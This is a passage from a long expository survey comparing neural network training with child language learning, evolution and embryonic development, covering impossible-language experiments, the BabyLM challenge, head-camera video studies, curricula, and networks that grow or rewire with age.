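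The failure has almost no practical effect, because only about one string in 5 million has more than 38 *a*s, but it shows that the network had not learned the exact rule. However, a network trained on just ten examples, with at most four *a*s, was correct up to 51 *a*s. This is so far beyond its training data that much of the ability must have come from its initial weights.

Initial weights can also have a lasting effect when the loss contains no prior. In the earlier example of two weights that must add up to 2, training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), but training from (4, −4) ends at (5, −3). Both solutions fit perfectly, so further training changes nothing. The initial weights act as a preference where the data don't determine the answer, but this preference is weaker where more training can still lower the loss.

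Artificial languages can help even without meta-learning. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues trained transformers first on formal languages with nested structure, such as correctly matched brackets, and then on ordinary text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed about a third fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as one trained only on ordinary text. The bias it gained from the formal languages, which contain no nouns or verbs, is much broader than knowledge of those categories.

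### Impossible languages

If children have an innate grammar, there should be languages they cannot learn in the normal way. Linguists often cite a language with a rule that depends on counting words, since the rules of known languages depend on phrases. Chomsky and others claimed that language models learn such "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, and so reveal nothing about human language.

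*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models on altered English. Some versions shuffled the words, either at random or by a fixed rule for each sentence length, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. The versions closest to English replaced the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural with a marker four words or word pieces after the verb. In the control version, the marker came immediately after the verb.

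The models learned the unaltered or control versions best. Random shuffling was hardest, followed by fixed shuffling of whole sentences, while reversal and delayed markers made much less difference. In a closer test, models trained with delayed markers learned where the markers should appear, but less well than the control models did. Kallini and colleagues attribute the pattern to a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to be close together.

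Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that the models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and argue that the hardest ones were simply random or more complex. That explanation clearly holds for random shuffling, which destroys information, but less clearly for the fixed rules. If a rule can be undone, the altered text contains exactly as much information as the original, and an ideal predictor would do equally well on both. Any difference in difficulty then reflects a preference in the learner, though that preference need not be specific to language.

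Another weakness of the counting experiment, Tim Hunter argued in 2025, is that it does not compare counting with a rule based on phrases. Placing a marker immediately after the verb requires no knowledge of phrases either, so the experiment mainly compares a short distance with a longer one. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues add that Kallini and colleagues had no principled way to rank languages by how impossible they are.

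Attempts to repeat the result have produced conflicting answers. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was usually easier than versions with neighbouring words swapped, but harder than the fully reversed version in seven of the nine languages. This count gives small and large differences equal weight, though, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently from the original study and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start, and they acknowledge that such choices could have changed the results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports new experiments that agree with Kallini and colleagues.

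### What language models can show about innateness

Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the original experiment, think a model can be informative even if it learns some impossible languages. They reply to Bowers and Mitchell that every impossible version in that experiment was harder to learn than English. They add that people may not meet the proposed standard either, since participants in a 2003 study learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Other linguists cite the same study for its finding that the two versions engaged different brain regions.

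Futrell and Mahowald mainly argue that language models count against the view that the biases needed for language must be specific to language and must absolutely exclude some grammars, but not against innate biases as such. A large network can represent a vast range of functions, and what it learns depends mostly on which of them it is biased toward. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that every learner has some absolute limits. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but reply that those limits explain little about what large networks learn.

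Both sides often draw broader conclusions than this evidence supports. If a model without built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule, that shows the rule can be learned from that data without built-in grammar, but not that children learn it the same way. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack some general ability that children have. Most successful models have also been trained on far more words than any child hears, so some researchers train models on smaller amounts of text.

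Experiments on impossible languages also lack the most important comparison, because nobody can raise a child on a language whose rules depend on counting words and see whether the child learns it.

### Does pre-training stand for evolution or childhood?

Developers usually pre-train a language model on general text before training it further for a particular purpose. If pre-training stands for childhood, the model is born with random weights, and its innate endowment is its architecture, training objective and schedule. The amount of text it needs then counts against using it as a model of a child.

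If pre-training stands for evolution, the pre-trained weights are the endowment, and only later training counts as the model's own experience. The huge amount of text used in pre-training is then less of an objection, because evolution had a very long time. But the endowment then includes detailed representations of English, which no child inherits. The weights also avoid the genomic bottleneck. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights holds 128 billion bits, more than a hundred times Shuvaev and colleagues' figure for the human genome.

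Someone who uses the evolutionary reading to excuse the amount of training data can't also use the model as evidence that children can learn grammar without innate knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by deciding in advance that improving the genomic network stands for evolution and training the network it generates stands for learning within one lifetime.

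## What do networks learn from the data a child receives?

To compare networks with children more fairly, some researchers train the networks on roughly what a child receives, such as transcribed speech, children's books or video from a camera on a baby's head.

### How many words does a child hear?

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including overheard speech between other people. That amounts to 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. The amount of speech addressed to the child can differ tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

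Companies seldom say how much text their newest models read, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, which it released in April 2025. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a rule of thumb for English, that is 27 trillion words. Dividing by the upper estimate for a child gives

27 trillion / 84 million ≈ 320,000

words for every word a 12-year-old has heard. At 7 million words a year, a person would need almost four million years to hear that many.

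The gap has widened quickly. The website of BabyLM, a research competition, gives 1.4 trillion words for Chinchilla, a model from 2022.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 12 (upper estimate) | 84 million | 1 |
| BERT (2018) | over 3 billion | 36 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 17,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | 320,000 |

The comparison covers only words, but a child also experiences the things words refer to. A child who has heard the word "dog" a few hundred times has probably also played with one. Qwen3's text also differs from what a child hears, because it spans 119 languages and includes computer code.

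Even when a network is trained on no more text than a child receives, its success shows only that the data are enough for that learner. A failure is weaker evidence, because another team may succeed with the same data a year later.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, teams have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). Ten million words is about what a child hears in the first two to five years. One of the main tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. Another, based on GLUE and SuperGLUE, gives the model extra training on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

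ELC-BERT won both tracks in 2023. Each of its layers can draw on the output of every earlier layer in adjustable proportions. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 85 percent on BLiMP and 74 overall. Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84 and 71.

ELC-BERT's overall lead came from a test of which rules a model tends to learn. In one part of this test, the training labels fit both "the sentence contains an adjective" and "the sentence contains the word *the*", and the test sentences show which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. The test made up a fifth of the total, so this difference was worth about 4 points, more than the whole lead. Llama 2 scored higher on the understanding tasks, 84 to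 78.

GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP, a grammar test, which was within 2.5 points of the human score. But on a new test of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50 percent, the best model reached only 58.4 percent. The training text may not contain this knowledge, or the networks may learn grammar more readily than facts.

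In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher. One successful entry went through its data 72 times, whereas a child hears their input only once. From 2025, the organisers therefore limited the total number of words a model could train on, counting repeats, to the equivalent of about ten passes through the data. They retrained GPT-BERT within this limit, and no new entry in the Strict track matched its score on the language tasks.

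| Year | Best entry, 100 million words | Best entry, 10 million words | What the score averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT, 74 | ELC-BERT, 66 | Grammar, understanding, preferred rules |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT, 75.7 | GPT-BERT, 70.4 | Grammar, understanding, world knowledge |
| 2025 | Simple-Diffusion, 58.4 (retrained GPT-BERT: 63.0) | AMLM-Hard-Decay, 58.3 (retrained GPT-BERT: 57.3) | A wider set of language tasks |

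The organisers added harder tasks and rewrote the evaluation software in 2025, so that year's drop in scores doesn't mean that models got worse. AMLM-Hard-Decay, the 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words, hides the words that the model currently predicts worst.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, also scored how closely the models resemble people. They checked, for example, whether people take longer to read words that a model rates as unlikely, and whether models and children learn words in the same order. With 10 million words, the model that most resembled people scored 31.5 on these measures and 53.2 on the language tasks, while AMLM-Hard-Decay scored 8.4 on resemblance and 58.3 on language. In the other tracks, the two scores tended to rise together, so better language performance doesn't always mean less resemblance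 to people.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) introduced a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, ahead of a workshop planned for late October 2026. On the 8 September leaderboard, the top model trained on 10 million words scored 42.25 overall, an average of nine measures that include resemblance to people. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who developed the top model with an automated research system, reported these figures themselves in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Ten leading models scored between 36 and 41 percent on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 37.5 percent.

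Their BLiMP scores, between 67 and 73 percent, were also well below the 81.2 percent that GPT-BERT reached in 2024 with the same amount of text. The limit on repetition probably explains part of the difference. More text still helps, since the best 100-million-word entry had reached 80.75 percent on the English test by May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

The official text only roughly resembles what children hear. In 2023, 5 percent of it was child-directed speech and 31 percent was film subtitles. The organisers raised the share of child-directed speech to 29 percent in 2024. They later released a cleaned version, after other researchers found that the text contained more hateful and toxic sentences than the data used for BERT.

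### Does child-directed speech help?

In many cultures, adults speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues reported that BabyBERTa, a small model they trained on about 5 million words of such speech, learned roughly as much grammar as a standard model trained on about 6,000 times as many words. This suggested that child-directed speech might be unusually good training material.

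Later comparisons used equal amounts of text. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on transcripts of speech to children usually did worse on grammar tests than models trained on Wikipedia. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) reports that when models learned only French or only English, child-directed speech improved their judgements of grammar, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning. The pattern was the same in three architectures. The choice of test sentences may explain some of the disagreement between the papers, because models do better on sentences made of words that were common in their training data.

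Children might also use grammar to work out what verbs mean. A child who hears "she's gorping the ball to him" can guess that gorping is something like throwing. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) removed grammatical information from several kinds of training text and tested how well models learned verb meanings. Removing it harmed learning in every case, but less with speech than with writing, whether the speech was addressed to children or adults. The advantage may therefore come from spoken language in general.

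Variation sets, which are runs of rephrasings such as "Put the ball in the box. Put it in. In the box," are peculiar to speech with children. Hu and colleagues describe an entry that added artificial variation sets to its training text. Changing the proportion of variation sets could improve the scores, but not consistently. GPT-4 wrote the rephrasings, so the entry also drew indirectly on the much larger amount of text used to train GPT-4.

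These experiments don't test one likely benefit of child-directed speech, holding a child's attention, because a network processes every word of its training text whether or not the text is engaging.

### A camera on one child's head

In the SAYCam project, three children wore head cameras for one to two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives the totals as 221, 141 and 137 hours. If a toddler is awake for 12 hours a day, even the longest recording covers 2 or 3 percent of the child's waking hours over that period.

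In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours from the child with the most video to test whether a network could learn what words refer to. They paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. One part of their network turns a frame into a list of numbers and another part does the same for an utterance. The similarity *s* between the two lists determines how strongly the network matches them:

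probability that utterance *i* goes with the frame = e^(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*sⱼ*/*T*)

The sum runs over all utterances in the batch, and *T* is a constant. If *T* is 0.1, an utterance with a similarity of 0.5 gets about 7.4 times the probability of one with 0.3. Training raises the probability of the utterance that someone spoke at that moment. The method gives the network no list of objects and no rule that words name things.

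To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from the same child's video. Across 22 words, it chose the right frame 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances during training so that words no longer matched what the camera recorded, accuracy fell almost to chance. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, reached 66.7 percent on the same test.

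The network did much worse on unfamiliar pictures, averaging 34.7 percent accuracy over 64 words on photographs of single objects against a white background. Much of what it had learned was probably tied to the look of one home. It also received typed words, whereas an infant first has to find the words in a stream of sound. The result shows that a simple matching procedure can learn some common nouns from part of one child's experience, but it provides little evidence about verbs or words for things out of sight.

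In 2025, Vong and Brenden Lake extended the experiment to all three children, using automatic transcription. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned links between words and objects, so the first result did not depend on one unusual child.

Emin Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, without language. Some networks learned to represent images as lists of numbers, and others learned to fill in missing parts of images. On recognition tasks, the best networks of the first kind averaged about 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks formed broad categories without labels but represented individual objects less distinctly. The second kind could continue an object's rough outline and colour, but not its fine details. Results from the other two children were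 similar.

Orhan and Lake still needed some labelled examples to adapt these networks to recognition tasks. Their results show that the networks' internal activity contains useful visual information, but not that the networks can recognise objects without labelled examples.

A newer collection, BabyView, had grown to 863 hours of video from 31 children by 2026. That year, *EgoBabyVLM* introduced a benchmark that compares training on BabyView with training on adults' head-camera video, instructional videos and captioned photographs. BabyView has sharper video from a wider range of homes, but averages only 28 hours per child, so it is better for studying children in general than one child's whole experience. When Bria Long and colleagues introduced BabyView, they found that networks improved when trained on more of this video but still performed worse than networks trained on curated collections,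 especially in vision.

### Starting small

Children have simple experiences before complicated ones, partly because adults simplify things for them and partly because infants can't yet take in more. Jeffrey Elman argued in 1993 that this could be essential to learning. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" instead of "sees", the network has to retain information about "boys" across the clause. The network failed when it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start.

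Elman found two ways to train the network successfully. In one, he began with simple sentences and increased the share of complex ones in steps. In the other, he used the full mixture throughout but erased the network's memory after every three or four words, then gradually lengthened this interval. The second method resembles the growth of a child's memory.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) did not find this advantage in similar networks. Their networks learned the full language from the start, and starting small made the results worse as the language became more like English. In English, for example, dogs bark but books do not, so the words in a clause help predict one another, and a network that sees only simple sentences or short spans misses some of these clues. Rohde and Plaut also argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, so the training does not need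 to be staged. They suspected that Elman's training settings, particularly very small initial weights, had caused the original failure.

Results from BabyLM mostly support Rohde and Plaut. Curriculum learning, in which training examples follow a planned order, has been among the most popular approaches every year and has rarely done well. Warstadt and colleagues describe one 2023 team that systematically tested many orders and found few improvements. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that entries with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than others after adjusting for their other methods (*p* = 0.055). Teams chose their own methods, so this difference could partly reflect which teams chose a curriculum.

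Researchers still use a modified form of Elman's growing memory. The organisers trained the GPT-BERT models of 2025 on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60 percent of training, then 256, and finally 512. Short passages also save computation, so this practice is not evidence that a growing memory improves learning.

A falling learning rate may hide some benefits of training on data in a planned order. In 2025 Kairong Luo and colleagues trained language models on text sorted from lower to higher quality. The sorted order clearly beat a random one at a constant learning rate, but most of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell during training, as it usually does, because the best text arrived when the weights could hardly change. They sorted by quality rather than difficulty, but any curriculum that puts its most useful examples last could have the same problem.

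Evidence that training in developmental order helps is stronger in vision. Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) grouped infants' head-camera video by age and trained networks on the groups in different orders. Starting with video from the youngest infants gave the best results. They attributed this to the simple, slowly changing scenes that infants see before they can move around.

### Eyesight that sharpens

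Newborns see perhaps a twentieth as much detail as adults, and their vision sharpens over months and years. Achille and colleagues found that prolonged early blur can permanently harm a network, but blur that clears early enough might help. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed this benefit in 2018 to explain why children born with cataracts often have lasting trouble recognising faces after treatment. These children's first useful vision, after surgery, is sharper than a newborn's, so they may never learn to use the overall layout of a face. When the researchers trained networks on blurred faces and then on sharp ones, the networks used larger patterns and recognised faces better across different levels of blur.

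In a 2021 study by Hojin Jang and Frank Tong, networks trained on blurred and then sharp images kept their tolerance of blur when the images showed faces, but lost it when they showed objects. Early blur alone may therefore not explain how adults recognise blurred objects.

Researchers also measure whether a network relies on shape or on texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting clues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and calculated

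shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People gave the shape answer about 96 percent of the time, and a standard network trained on ImageNet did so about 22 percent of the time.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitates the development of infants' sensitivity to contrast and colour as well as their early blur. The training images improve on a schedule based on measurements of human vision. Networks trained this way relied on shape much more than usual and recognised distorted images better. This is promising evidence that early limits on vision can have lasting benefits for object recognition, which blur alone had failed to produce. It is less clear how closely the schedule matches infancy, because nothing in biology determines how many training images correspond to a month of life.

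### What the recordings leave out

A network trained on recordings can't choose where to look or ask what something is. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein showed that such choices can matter to animals. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around a drum and its movements moved the other, which rode in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but later only the kittens that had walked responded normally to depth.

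Head-camera video preserves some effects of a child's own actions. According to *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views for Training Generalizable Image* (2021), infants' views of objects are more varied than their parents'. In 2018, Sven Bambach and colleagues found that toddlers' views also trained better object recognisers than parents' views did. However, an ordinary head camera doesn't record exactly where the child is looking. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025) tested whether this information helps by cropping each frame of adults' video around the place where a person would probably look. Networks trained on the cropped video represented objects better.

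BabyLM has tested two other omissions. Adding pictures to the text has mostly not helped. No entry in the text-and-image track beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025, although a model in a separate 2025 workshop paper did. That paper also noted that the supplied image data may have held entrants back. Blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be essential, but it may speed up the learning of some words.

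In 2025, the organisers allowed larger language models to act as teachers, to imitate a parent's response. In their own version, a small GPT-2 model continues a passage, the teacher corrects the continuation, and the small model learns to prefer the correction. It scored 54.1 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 model that only read text, but it was slightly more human-like. In the winning entry, a Llama model rated the small model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model scored 54.4, well below the best models without a teacher.

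Even a better score would not have shown that 100 million words are enough, because Llama's ratings reflect the trillions of words it was trained on. Parents also know far more language than their children, but their responses depend on a shared situation, such as a spilt cup or a dog at the door, which these teacher models have no access to.

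## Is training more like development, learning or evolution?

Training a network on data from a child makes the network easier to compare with a child, but not with an embryo. Embryonic development differs from training in at least five ways, each of which limits the conclusions that the comparison can support. Some researchers prefer to compare training with evolution, and others have built artificial networks that develop in a stricter sense.

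### Five differences from an embryo

An embryo develops without examples of what it should become, while training corrects a network according to its errors on data. Neural activity does help shape embryos. Before a mammal's eyes open, for example, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas and help organise their connections to the brain. But these waves contain no information about a correct answer, so they are not an error signal.

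Mitchell and Cheney accept "programme" as a description of the steps that biologists observe in an embryo's development, but not as a claim that the genome contains a list of instructions. They also reject "blueprint", because distinct parts of the genome do not correspond to distinct parts of the body. They think "recipe" is better, because much of a recipe's result depends on physics and chemistry, but too vague to turn into a model. In their view, an embryo inherits conditions that reliably lead to a certain form rather than code that it executes.

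Cells also respond mainly to signals from nearby, whereas the corrections in training depend on the whole network. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. In the earlier example, with loss (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)², the slope for *w*₁ is 2(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)*w*₂. If *w*₁ stays at 1 while *w*₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the slope for *w*₁ changes from −0.5 to −0.32. Damage to one part of a network can therefore alter the corrections everywhere else, while a limb bud can still form a limb after a surgeon moves it to another part of the embryo. Animals do have some body-wide signals, such as the thyroid hormone that turns a tadpole into a frog, but these don't carry information about how much each cell contributed to a mistake.

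Embryos grow by cell division, but most networks have all their units and connections from the start. A unit in such a network has no ancestors, so when researchers say that units differentiate, they cannot mean that a lineage has branched. However, a network of fixed size can use more of its units as training proceeds, as Zhang and colleagues' wide networks did.

An injured embryo often returns to its normal form. If researchers damage a network and continue training it, the loss falls again, but the network may use different components. To show that a network regulates as Driesch's sea urchin embryos did, researchers would have to show that the same structure returns, not just the same accuracy. Natural selection has shaped embryos to recover, whereas a network will rebuild the same structure only if the data, architecture and loss happen to favour it.

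Development leads to an adult that can reproduce, but training stops when its operators decide, so "halfway through training" describes a position in a schedule rather than a degree of maturity. Many fish blur this difference by continuing to grow as adults, but even they become able to reproduce at a recognisable point.

Three of these differences disappear if we compare a network with a child who is learning. Children learn from examples, their knowledge has no fixed final form, and they can keep learning all their lives. Two differences remain: a child's brain gains and loses connections, and many neuroscientists doubt that it uses backpropagation.

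### Training as selection

Naomi Saphra argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers should study a network's training as biologists study evolutionary history. Otherwise, she thinks, they will invent a purpose for whatever they find in the finished network. She suggests four other explanations for a structure:

- It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost its original function.
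- It may be there because something else depended on it, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing.
- It may have won a competition, as a strong sense of smell can reduce an animal's reliance on sight.
- It may be a side effect, like DNA that has no influence on the body.

Her own work shows how training history can settle a question. She and her colleagues trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The runs might have been trapped in separate regions of the loss landscape, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

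Some neurons in image networks respond strongly to only one category, such as cats, and may be vestigial. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that preventing such neurons from developing improves performance. The network can therefore do without them, but a vestige must also have been useful once. In 2023, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues reported evidence that these neurons are useful early in training. In the networks they studied, selective neurons were most common in the first few epochs. Suppressing them early disrupted training, but suppressing them later had little effect.

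Saphra accepts that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Evolution requires a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, and mutations arise whether or not they help. A training run has a single network with no offspring, and each step moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss.

Vestiges may also disappear at different rates. If a weight no longer affects the loss, its gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But the usual penalty on large weights shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If an unused weight shrinks by 0.01 percent per step, it falls to 37 percent of its original size after 10,000 steps and to about 0.005 percent after 100,000. The number of vestiges in a network may therefore depend partly on the strength of this penalty, which engineers chose for other reasons.

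Erden and Faltings apply the idea of selection within a single network. Random initial weights contain an enormous number of small patterns, some of which happen to reduce the error. Gradient descent strengthens those and weakens the others. They regard this as a single round of selection, because training cannot create new variation afterwards. In the immune system, by contrast, cells that recognise an invader multiply and mutate, and selection acts again on the new variants. They think this difference explains why networks forget. Without new variation to select from, training on a new task alters the patterns that served the old one.

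The mathematics of deep linear networks gives the comparison with evolution some support. The equation for learning one mode, τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*), is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population that grows until it reaches the largest size its environment can support. When two pathways learn the same mode, their equations match those for two equally fit species that compete for one resource. But selection acts only on variants that already exist, whereas gradient descent also changes the patterns it strengthens. The trained network can therefore contain patterns that were not present before training.

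*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) describes the finished model as the set of circuits that survived "Darwinian selection". It defines a circuit's fitness as its spectral gap, a measure of how far one direction of change stands apart from the others. This definition is more precise than most talk of selection in training, but the paper presents only a heuristic rule for which circuits survive.

### The genome as a generative model

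Mitchell and Cheney reverse the comparison and use a neural network to explain the genome. Their model is the autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. After training on pictures of horses, the decoder can produce new horses. In the variational version, the encoder gives a range of likely values for each number, so the outputs vary in detail.

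In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. This fits the fact that many genes jointly influence most traits, and that genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in almost identical conditions.

Mitchell and Cheney note that an embryo, unlike an autoencoder, builds its own decoder as it grows. It also changes the latent variables along the way, by making some stretches of DNA accessible and others inaccessible. The encoder is arguably a weaker match, because an autoencoder's encoder takes in the image it compresses, but nothing in evolution takes in a body and writes its form into DNA. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how evolution assigns credit for an animal's success to particular parts of its genome.

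In this scheme, training corresponds to evolution, and using the trained decoder to make one image corresponds to development. A researcher who accepted it would look for developmental stages in the steps that produce an output, not in a series of training checkpoints. But Mitchell and Cheney offer the scheme to explain genomes, not to object to studying training as development.

### Networks that grow

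Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grow a network from a single unit. Each unit has a state, which is a list of numbers, and growth repeats four steps:

1. Connected units exchange information about their states and update them.
2. A small network uses each unit's state to decide whether to add a new unit.
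3. The new unit connects to its parent and its parent's neighbours.
4. Another small network sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two units it joins.

Every unit uses a copy of the same programme, just as most cells in a body use the same DNA. The programme stays the same size however large the network grows. Najarro and colleagues trained programmes by simulated evolution or gradient descent on tasks such as balancing a pole, and describe the results as competitive but not state of the art. The external score now shapes the programme instead of guiding growth directly, much as natural selection shapes genomes.

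*Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (Raghavan, 2019) describes a method that uses no error signal, even for learning. Units in the first layer produce spontaneous waves of activity, much like those in the retina before the eyes open, and a second layer organises itself in response by a local rule. The method still works when some first-layer units malfunction. But it builds only a simple layer that pools nearby inputs, so while it shows that local rules can wire a network, it does not show that they can train one to do a difficult task.

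Growing automata come closer to embryonic repair. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues published *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, in which a picture grows from one cell on a grid. Every cell repeatedly updates itself by the same rule, using only its own state and its neighbours' states, and training adjusts that rule until the cells form a chosen picture. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), some of Mordvintsev's virtual butterflies regrew missing parts without being trained to. Later versions, whose training included damage, repaired themselves better. These automata do have a target form, but only because their designers built one into the loss.

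Other networks change size while gradient descent trains their weights. In *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026), a unit splits if its average activity keeps changing a lot from one batch of data to the next. The new unit copies its parent's incoming weights with slight changes, and the two share the parent's outgoing weights equally, so the output hardly changes at first. The program removes units whose activity is low and steady. Networks that started at different sizes ended within similar size ranges when trained on the same data, although nobody had set a target size. The thresholds for splitting and removal still influence the result, and a unit's activity can change simply because two batches contain different examples.

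### One wiring rule for every age

Most of these methods evaluate a network only after it has finished growing, but a young fish has to swim and find food while its brain is still developing. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) therefore looked for a single rule that could wire a working network at every age.

Fehrman and colleagues' rule is a small network, here called the generator, that computes the weight of the connection between two neurons from their positions and the age of the brain. A second output can switch the connection off. They tested the generator on two simulated brains. One, loosely based on a fish, grows from 80 to 164 recurrent neurons, and the other, shaped like a ring, grows from 20 to 296. As the brains age, neurons also change position and respond faster, and the number of sensory cells doubles.

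The simulated animals had to swim towards a light or in the same direction as moving stripes. In the stripes task, the reward at each moment was

reward = cos(angle between heading and stripes' motion) × forward command

An animal that swims at full speed 60 degrees off course scores 0.5, and one that swims the opposite way scores −1. For each brain and task, Fehrman and colleagues evolved populations of 100 generators for 200 generations. They selected generators in some populations by their score on the youngest brain alone, in some by their score on the oldest alone, and in others by their average score across 3, 5 or 15 ages. Every generator had the same total number of trials per generation.

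They then tested the generators at 11 ages. Generators evolved for one age generally failed at others, and some made the animal turn continuously instead of following the stripes. Generators evolved for several ages performed much more consistently, even at ages not used to select them, and three ages were often enough. In the ring-shaped brain, all five generators evolved at three ages remained stable on the stripes task. Performance on the light task was less stable.

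The wiring changed considerably with age, but not in a consistent way. Some networks lost connections and others stayed densely connected. When Fehrman and colleagues removed all the neurons added after the start, performance usually fell for at least part of development, but two of the best generators evolved at 15 ages hardly needed the later neurons. The generators evolved only for the youngest brain failed at later ages even without new neurons, so the changes in position and speed were enough to disrupt them.

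The age input varied only for generators evolved at several ages, not for those evolved at a single age, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of evolving at several ages from the benefit of having information about age.

| | Embryo | Ordinary training | Fehrman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directs change | Inherited genes | Errors on data | An evolved generator |
| Signals | Mostly local | Corrections from the whole network | None; position and age set the weights |
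| Size | Grows | Fixed | Grows on a schedule the researchers set |
| After damage | Often returns to normal form | Returns to a low loss if training continues | The wiring does not respond |
| End point | Adult | The operators' decision | A final age the researchers set |

The system removes the error signal from the animal's lifetime and adds growth, although the researchers prescribed that growth instead of letting it evolve. It does not reproduce local signalling or repair. It also requires working behaviour throughout development, which is true of a larva but not of an embryo inside an egg.

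### Is this circuit vestigial?

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also found structure changing while behaviour stayed stable, this time in ordinary training. They studied how a billion-weight Pythia model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". Its accuracy was 99 percent by step 2,000 and 95 percent at the end of training, step 143,000. Early on, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. One of the early heads remained as a weaker route, while the other lost most of its role.

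To measure a head's role, Yao and colleagues replaced its output with an average value and calculated

necessity = (normal preference − remaining preference) / normal preference

The preference is the average logarithm of the ratio between the correct verb's probability and the wrong verb's. At the end of training it was 3.48, which corresponds to a ratio of about 32. Without the layer-13 head's information it fell to 1.15, a ratio of about 3. This is a 67 percent drop in the preference, so the head's necessity was 67 percent.

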